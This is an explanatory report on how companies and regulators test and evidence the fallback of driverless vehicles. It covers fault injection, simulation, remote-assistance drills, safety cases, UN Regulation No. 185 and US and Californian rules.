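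Waymo has generally removed safety drivers one area at a time. In early 2020, it was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, and only 5% to 10% of them were driverless. The driverless cars used only roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less and did not run in heavy rain or dust storms. By October 2026, Waymo was testing cars in downtown Detroit with nobody in the front seats, but it had announced no date for public service there, according to The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads*. A company can also reverse a step, as Waymo did that autumn when it withdrew its driverless cars from freeways.

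A company's announcement that it has removed safety monitors does not show how many of its cars still have one. Tesla started its Austin service with employees in the front passenger seat. Elon Musk, its chief executive, announced in January 2026 that it had removed them, but Tesla employees reportedly followed some of the cars in other vehicles. Signs that the whole Austin service was running unsupervised appeared only seven months later, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026). That report relied on a website that tracks the cars and was tentative, as was Bonk (2026), *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

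Tesla then expanded quickly. By 3 September it had reported more than a million unsupervised miles, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026), so it had driven well over half of them in about six weeks. Curry (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* that Tesla had been testing the Cybercab on public roads in Austin since about the start of July. In Detroit, where Tesla was still using test drivers in November, it had to fit about two dozen Cybercabs with temporary steering wheels. Without a steering wheel, a person in the car has far fewer ways to correct its driving.

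Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in the spring of 2025. Within weeks, it moved an observer from the back of the cab to the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, the truck's manufacturer. Aurora said that the truck did not need the observer to drive safely, and it planned to run another manufacturer's trucks without one in 2026. If the observer never takes over, the truck's record is evidence about driverless operation, because the truck still has to perform its own fallback. If the observer sometimes takes over, outsiders could not interpret the record unless Aurora published those takeovers.

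## What evidence besides crashes can show that a fallback works?

The main computer in a driverless car may run for years without failing, so engineers make it fail deliberately to test the fallback. They can learn more about the fallback from a few thousand of these failures than from hundreds of millions of ordinary miles, provided the deliberate failures resemble real ones.

### Breaking the car on purpose

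Engineers can test a fallback by deliberately causing faults, which they call fault injection. The cheapest way is on a test bench, where the car's real computers receive data from simulated sensors. Engineers can cut the power, freeze a camera image or delay messages between computers. At one fault every ten seconds, 30,000 faults take about three and a half days. Tests in a vehicle, like Kodiak's demonstration with the cut cable, are slower but include the real brakes, steering and wiring.

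A cut cable is easy to detect because the data stop at once. A computer that keeps sending a path half a second out of date may be more dangerous, since the safety computer still receives messages as normal. At 65 mph, the truck travels about 15 metres in that time. Kodiak's truck was also in the right-hand lane, next to the shoulder, when it lost its computer. A fault in the middle of a lane change would be a harder test.

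By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 injected faults without a bad outcome would put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but only if those faults were a fair sample of real ones. Engineers inject the faults they have thought of. If 5% of real failures are of other kinds and the fallback handles none of them, it will fail 1 time in 20 in service, even after a perfect test. A company can check how complete its list is by recording whether each fault that occurs in service was already in the tests.

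Fault injection is less useful against functional insufficiencies, because there is no part to break. Engineers can imitate an insufficiency by making the main software ignore an object, as Jackson and colleagues did with the cables on their model car, and checking whether an independent system brakes. Results are also harder to interpret when one neural network does the whole driving task. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan told the UN's working group in October 2026 that it can be difficult to reproduce what such a system did or find the root cause.

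### Track tests and simulation

A track test shows whether the car can carry out the fallback manoeuvre. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one test table in the UN global technical regulation written alongside Regulation No. 185 combines a fallback with a deceleration of 4 m/s². At that rate, a car needs 35 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 96 metres from 100 km/h. Engineers can check whether it stays in its lane while stopping and whether the parking brake then holds.

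A test track has few of the things that make stopping difficult in traffic, such as a van already parked on the shoulder. Test results from one place also may not apply in another. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British engineering company, advised against approving a car for a route in Milton Keynes if it had been tested only in Greenwich and Coventry.

Simulation can cover far more situations than track testing. Combining ten values each for speed, traffic, weather, road layout and moment of failure would give 100,000 test cases. A simulator running one case per second would finish in about 28 hours, while a track team spending 20 minutes on each case and working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 17 years.

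Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, suggest measuring coverage as the number of different tests that ended safely, divided by the number needed to represent the whole operational design domain (ODD). This is better than counting simulated miles, many of which may be easy. But a fallback with 99% coverage could still fail more than 1% of the time, because the missing 1% might be heavy spray at night, which could account for a large share of the times the fallback is needed on the road.

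The simulator itself also needs testing. A good method is to file its prediction for a track test before running the test. If the simulator predicts a stop in 35 metres and the car takes 36, its brake model is probably sound on that surface. The match doesn't show whether the simulated cameras lose the lane markings in rain as real ones do. Formal proof has a similar weakness. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues rate it highest for covering every case within a model and lowest for how realistic the model is.

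### Rehearsing an outage

A company can test its remote assistance with a drill, without stopping any cars in the road. It can send its assistants recorded scenes of dark junctions, at the normal rate and then at several times that rate, and measure how long they take to answer. Such a drill might have predicted the queue for remote help in San Francisco, which tests on a single car could not have done. In the earlier example with 20 assistants, a drill at 50 requests a minute would have shown that they could answer only 40.

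The response to a lost connection is harder to test, because cutting off 100 cars on public roads could cause the jam that the company wants to prevent. The company can cut the link on a closed site instead. It can also have every car in ordinary service calculate where it would stop if the link dropped at that moment, and log the answer without stopping. Comparing these logs for a weekday evening could show how many cars would have headed for the same lay-by, but not whether they would have reached it.

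Staff who expect a drill may perform better than they would on an ordinary night, so some drills should be unannounced. Drills also cover only emergencies somebody has imagined, and Koopman's earthquake would differ from a blackout. Regulators are beginning to consider the problem. In October, the United Kingdom suggested that the UN group might develop requirements for how a car behaves when expected remote support doesn't come, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

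An outside auditor can check whether a company prepares for such events. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has audited Waymo's remote assistance. Such an audit can establish that assistants have proper training, that written procedures exist and that managers follow up mistakes. It is weaker evidence of how well assistants perform, which matters because one wrong answer was enough to send a Waymo past a school bus. If an auditor checked 300 answers and found none wrong, the error rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. At that rate, a centre that handled 10,000 requests a day (an invented figure) would give about 100 wrong answers daily.

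### A safety case for losing the main computer

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence in one argument. The claim might be, for example, that a car reaches an acceptable stop after losing its main computer. "Acceptable" needs a definition, and here it means that the car hits nobody, leaves the live lane if it can reach a usable shoulder, and stays put until someone has checked that it may move.

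The claim depends on five smaller ones. Noticing a problem and responding well to it need separate evidence, and guidance from the University of York similarly separates recognising the edge of a system's operating domain from validating what the system does beyond it. All the results in the table are invented:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Failure rate it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The safety computer notices the loss | 30,000 faults injected on a bench, none missed | Below 1 in 10,000 |
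| The safety computer has no hidden fault of its own | A daily check | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Whatever stopped the main computer has not stopped the safety computer too | Engineers' analysis of shared power, cooling and software | Unknown |
| The car reaches its stopping place without hitting anyone | 300 clean stops on a track, backed by simulation | Below 1 in 100 |
| The place is acceptable and the car stays there | 300 stops in service, all reviewed and acceptable | Below 1 in 100 |

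The chance that at least one step fails cannot be greater than the sum of the separate chances. Without the third sub-claim, the sum is about 1 in 49. (Three of the figures are limits with 95% confidence, so the confidence that all three hold at once could be as low as 85%.)

The third sub-claim is the weakest. Suppose, as in the earlier example of two channels, that 5% of failures have a cause that disables both computers. Since the main computer has already failed, the chance that the safety computer has failed with it is 5%, or 1 in 20. This raises the total chance of failure to about 1 in 14. More bench tests would hardly change that figure, but reducing the share of failures that disable both computers to 1% would lower it to about 1 in 33.

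Cutting a cable cannot test whether the backup would survive whatever disabled the main computer, because it leaves the backup's power and cooling untouched. The best evidence comes from real failures in service, where the cause can also affect the backup. Suppose a main computer fails once in 10,000 hours. A fleet driving 200 million miles a year at an average of 25 mph would have 800 such failures a year. If every one ended in an acceptable stop, the fallback's failure rate would be below about 1 in 270. A new company with 100 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have about 36 failures a year, which could rule out only a rate above 1 in 12, so it has to rely mainly on its engineers' analysis.

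### Can a company argue its way to the answer it wants?

The best-known standard for such arguments is UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL published in 2020. Koopman was its principal author. The standard requires a company to write a safety case for a vehicle without a human driver, and it lists many hazards and common oversights to consider. It does not prescribe particular tests or set a maximum crash rate.

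Waymo published its own approach in 2023. To support the overall claim that the car poses no unreasonable risk, the company looks for hazards in the system's architecture, its behaviour on the road and the operation of the service. The last category would include a shortage of remote assistants during a blackout. Waymo also assesses how credible the arguments and evidence are. The paper explains the method but doesn't give outsiders the evidence for any particular fallback.

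Critics of safety cases object that a developer starts from the conclusion that its product is safe and then collects support for it. This happened with a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, and that they had missed the danger that destroyed it.

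An independent reviewer, the usual safeguard for a safety case, has to be able to obtain evidence that the developer did not select, for example by choosing 30 faults for the engineers to inject. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, whom Haddon-Cave also criticised, so independence alone is not enough.

It also matters who the reviewer works for. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's lobby group, complained that the draft GTR required an independent review without saying whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. It wants to allow internal reviewers from a separate part of the organisation, because outsiders would need access to trade secrets and there may be too few qualified people. An internal reviewer may well understand the software better, but her employer loses money if she delays the launch. An outside auditor whom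 the company pays also has a conflict of interest, though a milder one.

A developer can also list the ways its claim could be false, which safety engineers call defeaters. One defeater for the claim about the main computer is that it might keep sending plausible but wrong messages as it fails. The developer then has to produce evidence against this or admit that the risk remains. A list of defeaters is more useful to a critic than a list of successful tests because the critic can look for what is missing, though the critic still depends on the developer to disclose the worst ones.

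Monitoring in service can correct a safety case that was wrong from the start, especially if the company commits beforehand to what would count against it. Suppose it promises to withdraw its claim if two or more of the first 100 real computer failures end badly. If the true rate of bad endings were 1 in 1,000, the chance of a false alarm would be only 0.5%. If it were 1 in 20, the chance of detecting the problem would be 96%. However, the public would be exposed to the bad stops that reveal the problem.

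### What UN Regulation No. 185 requires

The UN's new regulation relies on all of these methods. It covers cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Its general standard requires an automated driving system (ADS) to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and not to create unreasonable risk. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the manufacturer must support this with a safety case, which a national approval authority reviews before the vehicle goes on sale.

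The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling risks from development until the vehicle leaves service. It must test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and no single method is sufficient (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). Once the vehicle is in service, the manufacturer must monitor it and report safety-related occurrences.

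The regulation is less definite about the fallback. It leaves open how and where a car reaches its mitigated risk condition, the UN's name for the minimal risk condition. The draft GTR, which shares the regulation's technical basis, was stricter about what a car does after a collision. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, its requirements included "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent".

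That rule would have kept the Cruise robotaxi still. The alliance objects that in many parts of the United States nobody with that authority arrives quickly. The objection is reasonable after a minor scrape on a fast road, where the earlier comparison of waiting and moving could justify waiting only 30 seconds. A remote check might often be a better condition for moving than a police officer's arrival.

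The vehicle must also carry a data recorder. The GTR requires images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the event was the collision, such a recording of the Cruise crash would have included most of the dragging but ended 1.8 seconds before the car came to rest. It would leave out most of a 36-second pullover unless something else triggered another recording.

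Governments were still working out the details this autumn. The United Kingdom listed open questions about how to define a mitigated risk condition, how to assess its risk and what a manufacturer must do afterwards. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UK also found requirements in the regulation with no provision for assessing them. A manufacturer could then have a duty that approval authorities have no clear instructions for checking.

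The regulation is not yet in force. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said it was expected to take effect in about a month, but the six-month period for objections runs until the end of January 2027. According to the United Nations, if objections don't block the regulation, it will take effect then, except in countries that reject it or choose not to apply it from that date.

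The UN regulation applies under a 1958 agreement whose members include the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. In the EU, a UN regulation also has to appear in the Official Journal, according to the European Commission (2025). Britain will add its own authorisation and licensing under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The United States, China and Canada belong to a separate 1998 agreement, under which the global technical regulation (GTR) has no legal force until a country writes it into its own rules.

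China's mandatory standard goes further on at least one point. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 system must be able to change lanes during its minimal risk manoeuvre, so a car that could only brake in its own lane would not qualify. The standard was published on 30 July 2026 and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

### Federal and Californian rules

As of May 2026, no US federal rule required an approved safety case or a test of the fallback, according to a review by Inside Global Tech. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects afterwards. NHTSA has studied how 81 existing standards could apply to automated vehicles. That work could remove obstacles to cars without steering wheels, but a brake standard, for example, does not test whether the software pulls the car over.

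The United States supported the UN's work on the GTR. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start the process of adopting a GTR or explain in writing why it can't. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) predicts that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into law. On 31 July NHTSA instead began collecting comments on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. The comment period is due to close a year later.

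By law, federal safety standards must be objective and measurable. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that there is no agreed way to measure a "competent and careful human driver". It also argues that reviewing safety cases before launch would amount to an approval system, which NHTSA has neither the authority nor the staff to run. The Alliance would accept a requirement to document a safety case, with audits after the vehicle is on the road.

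The phrase is vague, as the alliance says, but parts of a fallback are easy to measure. A federal standard could specify a track test in which an inspector disconnects the main computer at a set speed and the car has to stop on a marked shoulder within a set distance. This test would check only some of the sub-claims in the safety case, but it would be as objective as a braking test.

California regulates automated vehicles before any defect is found, with separate Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that a test driver has to watch the road, the vehicle and the automated driving system, and be able to perform the fallback immediately. The next permit allows testing without that driver, so evidence about the car's own fallback matters most at that stage.

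The department's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) also anticipated that when a road closes, police may direct a driverless truck onto a detour outside its ODD, where it may have to move to a minimal risk condition. The department can restrict a service before anyone gets hurt, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving in November. Congress may limit such powers. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, aims to replace differing state rules with a federal framework and would expand NHTSA's authority.

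### The records an outsider would need

None of these approval systems automatically gives the public a failure rate for the fallback. An outsider could estimate one from a table with a row for every demand:

| What to record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Cause, such as a dead sensor, weather or a lost connection | Whether good results for easy demands hide bad ones for hard demands |
| Stopping place and speed limit | Whether the stop was acceptable |
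| Time stopped | How long other people were exposed to the hazard |
| Time until a remote answer, and until a person arrived | How far the stop depended on staff |
| Secondary conflicts, such as another driver swerving or a blocked ambulance | Harm and near misses that never became a reportable crash |
| Software version | Whether an update made the fallback better or worse |
| Date, time and area | Whether one cause stopped many cars together |

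Secondary conflicts are the hardest to define. The European Commission presented the UN group with a test of two possible measures: the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision at current speeds. The data contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. In comparisons between a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the crash scored as riskier about 88% of the time on distance and about 83% on time to collision, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A stopped car would need different thresholds, because every vehicle approaching in its lane is on a collision course until it brakes or moves over.

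If 3,000 successful demands on the fallback were spread evenly over ten causes, each cause would have 300, enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 100 but not below 1 in 1,000. Monthly software releases would divide the demands further. An outsider would have to decide which versions were similar enough to combine, which would require knowing what had changed between them.

The table would also have to include the demands that the car missed. At one demand per 10,000 miles, the 50 misses in the earlier example come to one miss per 610,000 miles. Someone watching randomly chosen footage of a car driving at 25 mph would take an average of about 24,000 hours, or 12 years of full-time work, to find one. Searching footage from around the time of complaints, emergency calls and sudden braking would be much faster, but would mostly find misses that a person or system had already detected.

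Most of this table would reveal little about how a car works, though companies will worry about trade secrets, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation does about the UN's documentation rules. A company could label its software releases A, B and C and group the causes broadly, and an outsider could still see whether release C stopped in live lanes more often than release B.
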